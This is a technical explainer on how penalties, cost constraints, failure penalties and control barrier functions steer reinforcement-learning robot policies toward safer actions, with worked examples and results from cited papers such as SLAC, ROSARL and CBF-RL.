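# How incentives steer robot policy training toward safer actions

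## Rewards, costs and how a policy learns to prefer an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high totals. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, drive and handle objects, mostly in simulators, where collisions do no damage. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the robot to do its task without hitting people, breaking things or exceeding a limit such as a top speed.

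The training procedure's only information about danger is the numbers in its objective. If a risky shortcut scores higher than a careful detour, training makes the policy take the shortcut more often. Much of safe reinforcement learning therefore consists of changing how actions are scored. An incentive is any term in the training objective that raises the score of a safer action relative to a riskier one.

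### Policy, return, cost and advantage

A wheeled robot might have to cross a room to a door, with a glass vase close to the direct path. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its sensor readings into a probability for each possible action. After every step the simulator gives a reward, such as points for each half metre the robot moves closer to the door. One attempt at the crossing is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value.

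Cost is a separate number that records unsafe events. Here it is 1 for each step on which the robot touches the vase and 0 otherwise.

The return of a whole episode only roughly indicates which of its actions were good, so most methods use the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Suppose the robot is a metre from the vase and can pass close or swing wide, and the current policy does each half the time. From this point on, passing close brings an average return of 10 and swinging wide brings 6, because the detour takes longer. The average over both is 8, so passing close has an advantage of +2 and swinging wide has an advantage of −2.

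The same subtraction works for cost. If passing close leads to 3 steps of contact on average and swinging wide leads to 1, the average is 2, so the cost advantage is +1 for passing close and −1 for swinging wide. A positive cost advantage is bad because it means the action leads to more cost than average.

### One update of proximal policy optimisation

Many methods for safe robot training build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks it among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from episodes the current policy has just produced. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a simpler substitute for an earlier method that put a hard constraint on the size of each update. Each PPO update has four steps.

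1. *Collect episodes.* The current policy runs in the simulator, often in several copies at once, and the program stores every state, action and reward.

2. *Estimate advantages.* The true averages are unknown, so a second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from each state. The program then compares prediction with outcome. Say the network predicted 8, the robot received a reward of 1, and the prediction for the next state is 9. With a discount factor of 0.99 the step turned out better than predicted by 1 + 0.99 × 9 − 8 = 1.91. The usual estimator adds up these surprises over the following steps, with a weight that shrinks as they get further away.

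3. *Raise the probability of actions with positive advantage.* For each stored action the program computes the ratio r between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It then adjusts the network to increase the average of r times the advantage. Where the advantage is positive, a higher ratio improves the objective; where it is negative, a lower one does.

4. *Clip the change.* The advantages describe the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. Schulman and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, typically between 0.8 and 1.2, and use whichever of the capped and uncapped terms is lower.

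In the room, passing close starts with a probability of 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a term of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 would give 2.8 without the cap, but the cap holds the term at 2.4, so there is no further gain in this update. The cap limits only gains, so it doesn't prevent corrections. If the probability of a bad action has gone up by mistake, the uncapped term is lower, and the update uses it to push the probability back down.

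Clipping makes a large difference to performance. Schulman and colleagues trained variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With a clipping range of 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, worse than random, because the policy performed very badly on one task, which used a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. Ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70, so using clipping matters more than the exact range.

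PPO as described makes passing close to the vase more likely at every update. None of these steps involves the vase, so contact with it has no effect on the result.

### How a cost term reverses the preference

The simplest remedy is to multiply the cost advantage by a penalty weight and subtract the product from the reward advantage before the update. PPO then reinforces actions for which the result is positive.

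| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward advantage | +2 | −2 |
| Cost advantage | +1 | −1 |
| Combined, weight 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Combined, weight 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined, weight 3 | −1 | +1 |

At a cost weight of 1, the robot still learns to pass close to the vase, but each update toward that action is smaller. At a weight of 3, the preference reverses, and the same algorithm moves the probability of swinging wide from 0.5 toward 0.6. The crossover is at 2, where the risky action's extra return equals its weighted extra cost. This value depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubled every reward, the crossover would move to 4, and at a weight of 3 the robot would again learn to pass close.

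Practical algorithms differ in detail from the subtraction in the table. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) train one value network for reward and another for cost, and clip the two terms separately. They keep the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms for reward and the higher for cost, so that both estimates are pessimistic. They then weight the cost term and set it against the reward term. At the start of an update, when all ratios equal 1, this pushes the policy in the same direction as the table's subtraction, apart from a constant factor that the weight can absorb.

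Giving more weight to safety does not always produce a better policy. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) illustrate this in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path carries a high risk of falling in, but if the incentive to avoid the water is too strong, the robot stays well away from the pond and never reaches the rock.

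### The constrained problem

A designer who wants a safe robot seldom has a penalty weight in mind. What the designer can usually state is how much unsafe behaviour is tolerable. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes that statement as its starting point:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected return, J_C its expected total cost, and d the cost limit. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within the limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

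Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the CMDP as the field's standard formalism, arguing that safety specifications should be separate from task specifications. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In the constrained version, the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The usual method uses Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that rise and fall during training.

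One objection to the CMDP is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a cost function that leaves out a hazard gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not solve this problem, but argue that the methods for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that a cost carries over between tasks better than a reward does, because a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but reusing a cost function does not help with a hazard that nobody thought to record.

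### A worked example

A small invented example shows what a limit does to the best policy. Suppose that the available policies differ only in how much risk they take, so that a single number, the expected cost c per episode, describes each of them. A policy with expected cost c earns an expected return of

R(c) = 4c − 0.04c²

A robot that takes no risk stays put and earns no reward. Taking a little risk raises the return sharply, to 36 at c = 10. Further risk adds less and less, and beyond a certain point collisions slow the robot so much that the return falls.

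Without a limit, the best policy has c = 50 and a return of 100. With a limit of d = 25, the feasible policies are those with c ≤ 25. Return is still rising at c = 25, so the best feasible policy is exactly at the limit, with a return of 75. The limit halves the robot's unsafe events and reduces its return by a quarter.

The slope of the curve, 4 − 0.08c, is the extra return gained per unit of added cost. At the limit it equals 2, so allowing one more unit of cost would add about 2 units of return. This rate of exchange between risk and reward at the constrained optimum is similar to the crossover weight in the choice between passing close and swinging wide.

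Real training is far less orderly than this example, which is simplified to isolate the trade-off. Even a small policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 connection weights between those layers alone, and large robot models have millions of parameters or more. Nobody knows the curve that links cost to return. The program has only noisy estimates from a batch of episodes, and an update can make both cost and return worse.

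### A budget is not a guarantee

A limit of 25 on expected cost applies to the average across episodes, so the robot can still fail and a single episode can exceed 25. One policy might incur a cost of 25 in every episode, while another might incur none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the limit. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise the standard measure because it treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

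The average also covers different starting positions. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that a policy can satisfy the constraint overall and still be unsafe from particular states. For example, a robot might cross the room safely from most corners but regularly hit the vase when it starts from one particular corner.

For some hazards, the robot must never reach a certain state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, formalises this kind of requirement as a hard constraint on the cost of every step. A limit on average cost is equivalent only when costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, because any unsafe event with a positive probability would then raise the average above the limit. In practice designers usually choose a limit above zero, which *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes is incompatible with a hard constraint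 on each state. A large enough penalty for entering a failure state can also enforce the stricter requirement.

The limit also applies only to the policy that training is meant to find, not to the earlier policies the robot tries along the way. With neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the robot will never run an infeasible policy during training, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). This hardly matters in a simulator, but violations on a physical robot are real, which is why Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the final policy.

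### Safety Gymnasium

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one set of simulated tasks, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, and comes with a library of 16 algorithms.

In the navigation tasks, a robot moves through a cluttered space. It may have to reach a series of goals, push a box to them, press the right buttons or drive in a circle. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and move forward or back, to the four-legged Doggo and Ant. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar, knocks a vase or leaves a permitted area. The layout changes at random, so memorising a route doesn't help.

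In the speed-limited locomotion tasks, a simulated walker, runner or swimmer earns more reward the faster it moves, but incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends above a set speed. Reward and cost conflict directly, and the tasks have little randomness to obscure the result.

The customary cost limit is 25 per episode, and Ji and colleagues use it throughout. In a speed task, it allows an average of 25 steps per episode above the speed limit. Ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone, far exceeds the cost limit. Ant averaged a cost of 943.57 in the speed task, or about 944 steps per episode above the speed limit. The excess varies more in navigation, where Point reached 48.20 in the easier constrained version of the goal task, roughly twice the cost limit, and Car reached 398.81 in the corresponding button task, about sixteen times the limit.

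## Fixed penalties in the reward and how large they must be

The simplest incentive applies a penalty weight to the reward itself, before the program computes any advantages. At every step it subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost:

r′ = r − w × c

Here w is the penalty weight, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Subtracting the penalty from each reward also subtracts it from the total, so the best policy is now the one with the highest J_R − w × J_C.

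### What a weight buys

In the worked example, a policy with expected cost c has an expected return of 4c − 0.04c². Subtracting the penalty wc and setting the slope to zero gives 4 − 0.08c = w, so the best policy has an expected cost of (4 − w)/0.08.

| Penalty weight | Cost of the best policy | Its return | Cost if every reward doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 93.75 | 43.75 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 37.5 |
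| 3 | 12.5 | 43.75 | 31.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A weight of 2 gives a cost of exactly 25, the limit, and is easy to find here because the curve is known. On a real task the designer has to guess a weight, train a policy, measure its cost and try again.

The last column shows why a weight doesn't carry over to another task. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, as the crossover did for the vase. If the rewards double, the best policy at a weight of 2 has a cost of 37.5, which is 50% over the limit.

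With the original rewards, a penalty weight of 4 produces a robot that doesn't move. The first unit of risk adds at most 4 points of reward and the penalty subtracts 4, so taking risks can't increase the robot's total reward.

A robot's reward usually includes many penalties, each with its own weight. Two papers from June 2026 show that researchers still set these weights by hand. *HORIZON* (2026), which trains a legged robot, uses weights from 5 on errors in body height down to 0.00000025 on joint acceleration. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking policies for robots of different shapes, uses 40 for exceeding a joint's range, 2 for each self-collision and 0.0004 for joint torque. A reader can't infer the designer's priorities from these weights alone, because they partly reflect units. A squared acceleration can reach the millions, so it needs a tiny weight to stay comparable with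 a collision count.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that tuning took about two days for the walking policies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A policy for getting up after a fall took about a week to tune, largely because concerns such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts were difficult to express as penalties.

### Four penalties on a physical robot

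*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses fixed penalties to prepare a two-armed mobile robot for learning in the real world. The robot first learns short movements, each 50 control steps long, in a crude simulator without a specific task. A second policy then learns on the physical robot which movements to combine for a given task.

The penalties belong to the first stage. At each step the program subtracts

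- 0.01 times the squared size of the action,
- 0.1 times the squared change from the previous action,
- 0.2 if the robot collides with something, and
- 0.05 if the force on the robot is excessive.

An abrupt change with a squared size of 2 therefore receives the same penalty as one step of collision. The positive part of the objective rewards variety. It is high when a movement has a recognisable effect on one thing, such as the position of the base, and little effect on anything else.

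Hu and colleagues used the same four weights in every environment. Their penalties compete only with the reward for variety, not with a task reward, so a new task in the second stage doesn't change the balance between the penalties and that reward in the first stage. Using fixed weights here is therefore consistent with the table above.

The robot then practiced in the real world for 50 minutes on each of four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it with an obstacle in the way, pushing rubbish into a tray, and sweeping rubbish into a bag held in its other hand. Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with SERL, which learns from scratch on the robot, with RLPD, which continues learning on the robot with data from simulation, and with a policy trained in simulation and used on the robot unchanged. They tested each final policy ten times per task.

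| Method | Successes in 40 trials | Unsafe events during real training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| SERL | 0 | 45 |
| RLPD | 9 | 130 |
| Simulation only | 8 | no real training |

Four of SLAC's five unsafe events happened in the task with the obstacle. The gap between SLAC and the other methods is large, but it is hard to say how much of it the penalties explain. SLAC's robot also chooses among ready-made movements, while SERL's must find useful motions one control step at a time. In their ablations, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, but never the safety penalties alone. The task rewards in the second stage also penalise collisions and large forces, presumably for every method, so the other robots probably had an incentive to be careful. RLPD also trained in simulation first, for as many steps as SLAC, so simulation training alone cannot explain the gap, though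 only SLAC's robot began its real practice with movements that the four penalties had already shaped.

### Penalties for failure

For events that must never happen, such as a fall down the stairs, designers usually end the episode and subtract one large penalty from the reward. They then need to work out how large the penalty must be and whether it distorts the policy in other ways.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) answers both questions using the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. In the paper's example, a robot drives along a shelf. Every position on the shelf is in the kernel. A robot in mid-air is outside the kernel even though it hasn't hit the floor yet, because no action can save it.

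Their main theorem assumes that a robot outside the kernel fails within some maximum time. Any penalty above a finite threshold is then exact, meaning that every best policy for the penalised problem is also a best policy among those that never fail.

From any state inside the kernel, the robot can follow a policy that never fails and so never incurs the penalty, which gives the state's value a lower bound that doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Outside the kernel, the robot is certain to fail before the deadline, so every increase in the penalty lowers the value of those states. At some finite penalty, the best state outside becomes worse than the worst state inside, and above that size leaving the kernel is never the best choice. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policy is best from inside the kernel, because policies that never fail don't incur it and keep their order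 relative to one another.

In the shelf example, the robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. While it falls, it gains 1 point per second. Suppose it starts at the edge, needs 5 seconds to reach the far end and would fall for 1 second, and that a reward received after t seconds is multiplied by e^(−t). Driving to safety then has a value of −0.99. Falling has a value of 0.63 minus 0.37 times the penalty, which is discounted because it comes a second later. The two values are equal at a penalty of 4.42, so with any smaller penalty the best policy from the edge is to drop off the shelf.

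Even without the reward for falling, which a sensible designer would leave out, the break-even penalty is 2.70, because a fall also ends the losses on the shelf.

The second example in *Safe Value Functions* is a simplified satellite that must keep its distance from a planet within bounds. It shows how much the task reward matters:

- If the satellite earns 1 point for sitting at the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough.
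- If it earns 1 point for being near the target at any speed, it needs a penalty of 111. The reward now also pays a satellite that is passing through too fast to stop.
- If it loses points for high speed and for using its thruster, the figure is 136, because some perfectly safe states have become unpleasant to stay in.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The theorem covers a limit of zero. For a limit above zero, a fixed penalty may not single out the right policy. Massiani, Heim and colleagues show this with a robot that can choose between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns a reward but leads to failure. The constraint allows a little risk, so the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best penalised policy always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the two actions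 are worth the same, so every policy scores equally well however often it takes the risk, and training could end at any of them.

This problem doesn't appear in the worked example because its curve bends, so each weight picks out a single policy. But mixing two policies at random gives returns and costs on the straight line between them, and no fixed weight can single out a chosen point along that line. This is one reason to adjust the weight during training instead.

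The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If random disturbances can make the robot fail from anywhere, no policy is perfectly safe. Massiani, Heim and colleagues expect failure penalties to harm performance in that case, and recommend a limit on risk instead. The proof also requires training to find the exact optimum. It is still unknown whether a finite penalty is enough when the policy and value function are neural networks, as they are in robots.

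Even the assumption about time is stronger than it looks. In a smooth model of a balancing robot, the closer the robot is to the tipping point, the longer it takes to fall, with no upper limit. According to the paper, real machines don't hover like this, and the flaw lies in the model.

The result is also weaker for the many training algorithms that add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, to keep the robot trying new actions. With this bonus, every action keeps some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained policy exactly, although larger penalties can bring the trained policy as close as desired. Above a finite threshold, however, the most probable action in each state matches the constrained policy, so the designer can train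 with randomness and then have the robot always take the most probable action.

As a side effect, the bonus also favors paths away from a cliff edge, because fewer actions are safe there and a safe policy can collect less of the bonus. In the paper's grid world, a larger bonus moved the most likely path away from the edge and made the trip to the target longer. Robots trained this way also coped better with random errors in their actions.

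### Why late failures need larger penalties

When a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian, the collision may still be two seconds away. Until then the car may go on earning reward for its speed, and discounting makes the collision penalty count for less because it comes later.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a formula for how large the penalty must be in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They assume that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within H steps. After failure, the robot receives a reward of −C at every step forever. The discount factor is γ.

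An unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps and then −C for good. The discounted total is

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the robot able to stay safe forever. The worst that can happen is r_min at every step, for a total of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

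Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In practice the episode ends at the failure, so the program applies a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), the sum of the infinite series of discounted penalties.

| Discount factor | Steps to failure, H | Minimum C per step | Equivalent lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.653 | 65.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

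With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that occurs after 50 steps needs about six times the penalty of one that occurs after 10. With a factor of 0.9, it needs about a hundred times as much, because discounting removes more than 99% of a penalty's value over 50 steps. The shelf robot's threshold also grows exponentially with the length of the fall, from 4.42 for a 1-second fall to about 295 for a 5-second fall.

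These worst-case figures compare the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one, so a smaller penalty will often be enough. They still suggest a practical rule, which Massiani and colleagues draw from their own formula. If one unrecoverable state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For the car, that would mean penalising driving too fast to stop as well as the collision.

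Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm, SMBPO. It learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recomputes C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. On four simulated tasks in which a robot must run without falling over or hitting its head, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of several safe-learning methods without such a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. The formal guarantee requires a model whose predictions always include the true next state. The practical version averages over several imperfect models, so the evidence for it is only experimental.

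### Estimating the penalty during training

Both formulas contain quantities that a designer rarely knows, such as the longest time to failure. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that the program can estimate for itself.

One example is a chain of four states in which every move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. The other leads through an intermediate state to the goal. If entering the unsafe state gives the same −1 as any other move, failing immediately gives a return of −1 and reaching the goal gives −2, so the best policy is to fail. The goal becomes the better option only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

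The penalty must be larger when the outcome of a move is uncertain. If the last move succeeds only one time in ten, the robot needs ten attempts on average and loses about 11 points on the safe route. The penalty must then exceed 11 points to keep the robot from giving up.

The general formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state, which the paper calls the Minmax penalty, is the lower of r_min and

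(r_min − r_max) × D / K

D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, under any policy that is certain to end it. K is the controllability, which measures how strongly the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain outcomes and falls toward 0 as outcomes become more random. In the chain without randomness, r_min is −1, r_max is 0, D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives the correct value of −2.

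*ROSARL* states that any unsafe reward below the Minmax value makes the best policy as safe as possible, and that any unsafe reward above it makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task. The second claim looks too strong. Suppose that reaching the goal in the chain gives a reward of 1 and the move before it gives −0.01. The formula now gives a Minmax value of −2.02. An unsafe reward of −0.5 is above that value, yet reaching the goal is still the better option, with a total reward of 0.99 against −0.5. It is therefore more prudent to treat the Minmax value as a penalty that is large enough than as the smallest one that works.

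Computing D and K exactly would require knowing the outcome of every policy, so the algorithm instead estimates the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards so far and the lowest and highest predictions of the value network. If the predictions have ranged from −3 to 12, it sets the reward for the next unsafe state to −3 − 12 = −15. This treats K as 1. In a more random environment, the robot fails more often, which lowers the predictions and automatically increases the penalty.

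In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared the estimate with fixed penalties of up to 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimate balanced safety and learning speed well. It also grew when the robot's moves became less reliable. A harder test used a goal task from Safety Gym, changed so that any collision ended the episode. The baselines were two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor. Over ten runs, all three continued to collide often. TRPO with the estimated penalty collided far less and still reached the goal, although its returns were lower.

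The method applies only to failures that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Its policies are very cautious and take long detours. The paper suggests that future work scale the penalty by severity, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

### Why training suffers from large penalties

Any penalty above the threshold gives the same best policy, so in theory a designer could choose an enormous one without using these formulas. The size of the penalty can still matter during training, which has to find that policy starting from one that performs poorly.

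Suppose a robot earns 5 points more by crossing a room than by standing still, before any penalty for accidents. At first it has an accident in 20% of its crossings, but with practice this would fall to 1%. If the penalty for an accident is 100 points, the robot initially loses an average of 20 points per crossing, which outweighs the 5 it gains. Training therefore makes crossing rarer, and the robot never gets the practice that would reduce the average loss to 1 point. If the penalty is 20 points, the average loss starts at only 4 points, so crossing is better than standing still from the start, and the robot improves with practice.

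Large penalties also make the estimates worse. If an accident carries a penalty of 1,000 points and the value network misjudges its probability by one percentage point, the prediction is off by 10 points. The choice between passing close to the vase and swinging wide depended on advantages of 2 points, which an error of that size would outweigh.

When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand to different fixed values in experiments, higher values led to fewer violations but slower growth in reward. *Safe Value Functions* recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though its theorem sets no upper limit.

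In the extreme case, a legged robot stops moving. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot was supposed to follow speed commands, but it could learn to stand still instead because that kept several of the penalties low. The remedy was to multiply all penalties by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1, so that the robot learns to walk in any way it can before it learns to walk well. *GeCCo* (2025) trains legged robots to place their feet on chosen targets. Its penalties for wrong or broken contacts also start at zero, but they grow with the difficulty level, which rises only after the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode.

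Starting without penalties is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would leave unsafe actions unpenalized early in training, when the policy is least skilled.

In *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021), a robot had to turn itself in mid-air before landing. When it started at a large angle, early policies didn't move, which incurred a steady penalty for facing the wrong way but avoided the risk of a collision. The researchers began with easier starting positions and raised the discount factor to 0.9995. A penalty 1,000 steps away then keeps about 61% of its weight, compared with less than 0.01% at a factor of 0.99, so staying still reduces the total reward by more.

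Sometimes the robot only postpones the task. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that earned its main reward for being at a target when time ran out and received larger penalties while walking than while waiting. It learned to wait and then sprint at the last moment. A small extra penalty for waiting far from the target countered this.

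### Ending the episode to escape penalties

In the shelf robot and chain examples, the robot gets a higher total reward by failing early. This can happen whenever penalties accumulate and failure stops them.

If a robot loses 0.1 points at every step, with 500 steps remaining and a discount factor of 0.99, it will lose about 9.9 discounted points by carrying on. If the penalty for crashing is 5 points, a robot that hasn't yet learned to earn any reward would do better to crash at once. The penalties, including some that the designer added for safety, would make crashing the better choice.

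One remedy is to raise the crash penalty above the total penalty the robot would receive by continuing. Another is to add a constant bonus for every step, so that the robot gains by staying in the episode. If the bonus is too large, the robot again learns to stand still. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) criticises a common reward for walking robots that pays 1 point per step even when the robot has fallen or stays in place. Withholding the point while the robot was falling produced more active walking in preliminary experiments.

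Ending an episode therefore discourages an action only if the robot would have gained by continuing. GeCCo ends the episode when the robot's body touches something. It also ends the episode when the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds, so the robot can't avoid contact by just standing still.

### What potential-based shaping can change

Designers often add extra rewards as hints, for example for moving toward the goal. Such hints can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of hint that leaves the best policy alone, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

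γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these terms cancel because, apart from discounting, the robot loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot's actions cannot change this sum, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

A well-chosen potential helps the robot learn faster by giving it feedback after each step on whether things are getting better, long before it reaches the goal or fails. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the purpose of reward shaping as learning the same optimal policy faster.

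The same property means it cannot turn an unsafe best policy into a safe one. Suppose the states next to the vase have a potential of −5 and all others have 0. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 5 points when it comes close and gets 5 back when it moves away, so passing close to the vase doesn't change its total reward. If it knocks the vase over and the episode ends there, it still gets the 5 points back, because the final potential is zero. If the designer leaves out those last 5 points, they become a real penalty, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

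When the task reward alone favours the risky route, a safety penalty must deliberately break the shaping rule that keeps the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping can still help the robot learn sooner which states lead to the penalty. If the designer wants the robot to keep away from a vase even when nothing breaks, the robot must lose reward for going near it and not regain that reward when it moves away.

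## Signals that penalise the approach to danger

A penalty for approaching danger applies on the same step as the action responsible, whereas a collision penalty comes after the choices that caused the collision. PPO's advantage estimates pass some of the collision penalty back to earlier actions, but with common settings its weight shrinks by about 6% per step, so an action 50 steps before the collision receives less than 5% of it. The value network compensates for this once it predicts collisions well, but it needs episodes with collisions to learn from.

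### A limit on the speed of approach

A control barrier function h is a function of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. For the vase, h could be the gap between the robot and the vase in metres. At every step the robot should satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(now)

The constant κ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the gap that the robot may close in one step. With a gap of 1.0 m and κ = 0.1, the next gap must be at least 0.90 m. An action that leaves 0.95 m incurs no penalty. An action that leaves 0.80 m falls short by 0.10 m and, at a weight of 50 points per metre, loses 5 points, even though the robot hasn't touched anything.

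A robot that always uses its full allowance is 0.90 m from the vase, then 0.81 m, then 0.73 m and so on, and never reaches it. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the condition limits the robot's speed toward the vase to 1 m/s at a distance of 1 m and 0.5 m/s at half a metre. The limit does not apply to movement sideways or away from the vase.

In the policy update, the penalty directly lowers the advantage of approaching too fast. Unlike potential-based shaping, it gives no offsetting reward when the robot moves away, so it can change which policy is best. It also penalises fast approaches that would have ended in a safe stop. A very small κ makes the robot move slowly around every obstacle.

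The signal is only as good as h. Suppose a heavy robot is 1 m from the vase, travels at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². It needs 1.33 m to stop, so it will hit the vase whatever it does. If it doesn't brake, it covers 0.1 m in a 0.05-second step. The remaining gap of 0.90 m exactly satisfies the condition, so the penalty is zero.

A better h subtracts the braking distance from the gap. The same robot then has h = 0.67 at 2 m from the vase. Another step at full speed lowers h to 0.57, below the required 0.60, so the penalty starts while the robot can still stop.

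### CBF-RL in simulation and on a humanoid

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier penalty with a safety filter during training, then removes the filter when the robot is in use. The filter reduces the robot's speed toward an obstacle to the permitted value and leaves its sideways motion unchanged. A short formula gives the corrected velocity, so the program doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step in each of 4,096 parallel simulations. The formula comes from a continuous-time version of the barrier condition, and Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error approaches zero as the simulator's time steps get shorter.

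They first tested the method on a simulated disc that had to reach a goal among obstacles. If the disc heads straight for an obstacle and exceeds the permitted speed by e, the penalty is

100 × (e + 1 − exp(−4e²))

The term e is the shortfall in the barrier condition. The rest penalises the filter's correction and levels off at 100 points. An excess of 0.1 brings a penalty of 13.9 points, and an excess of 1 brings 198. Progress toward the goal earns at most 20 points per step, and a collision loses only 1 point, so nearly all the explicit pressure toward safety comes from the penalty given before a collision.

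The success rates come from 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Training with both the filter and the penalty, rather than the penalty alone, improved success by only 0.8 percentage points once the filter was switched off, so the penalty accounts for most of the final policy's safety. The filter mainly helped during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning. It also seems to have helped when random disturbances affected the disc's motion, where the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the penalty alone in 87.6%. The 51.4% for ordinary training is a weak baseline because a collision penalty of 1 point is tiny compared with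 the reward for progress.

Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them to the real robot without further training. For obstacles, h was the distance to the nearest one, which the robot located with a depth camera. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, so the robot lost reward for moving its toe toward the step too fast.

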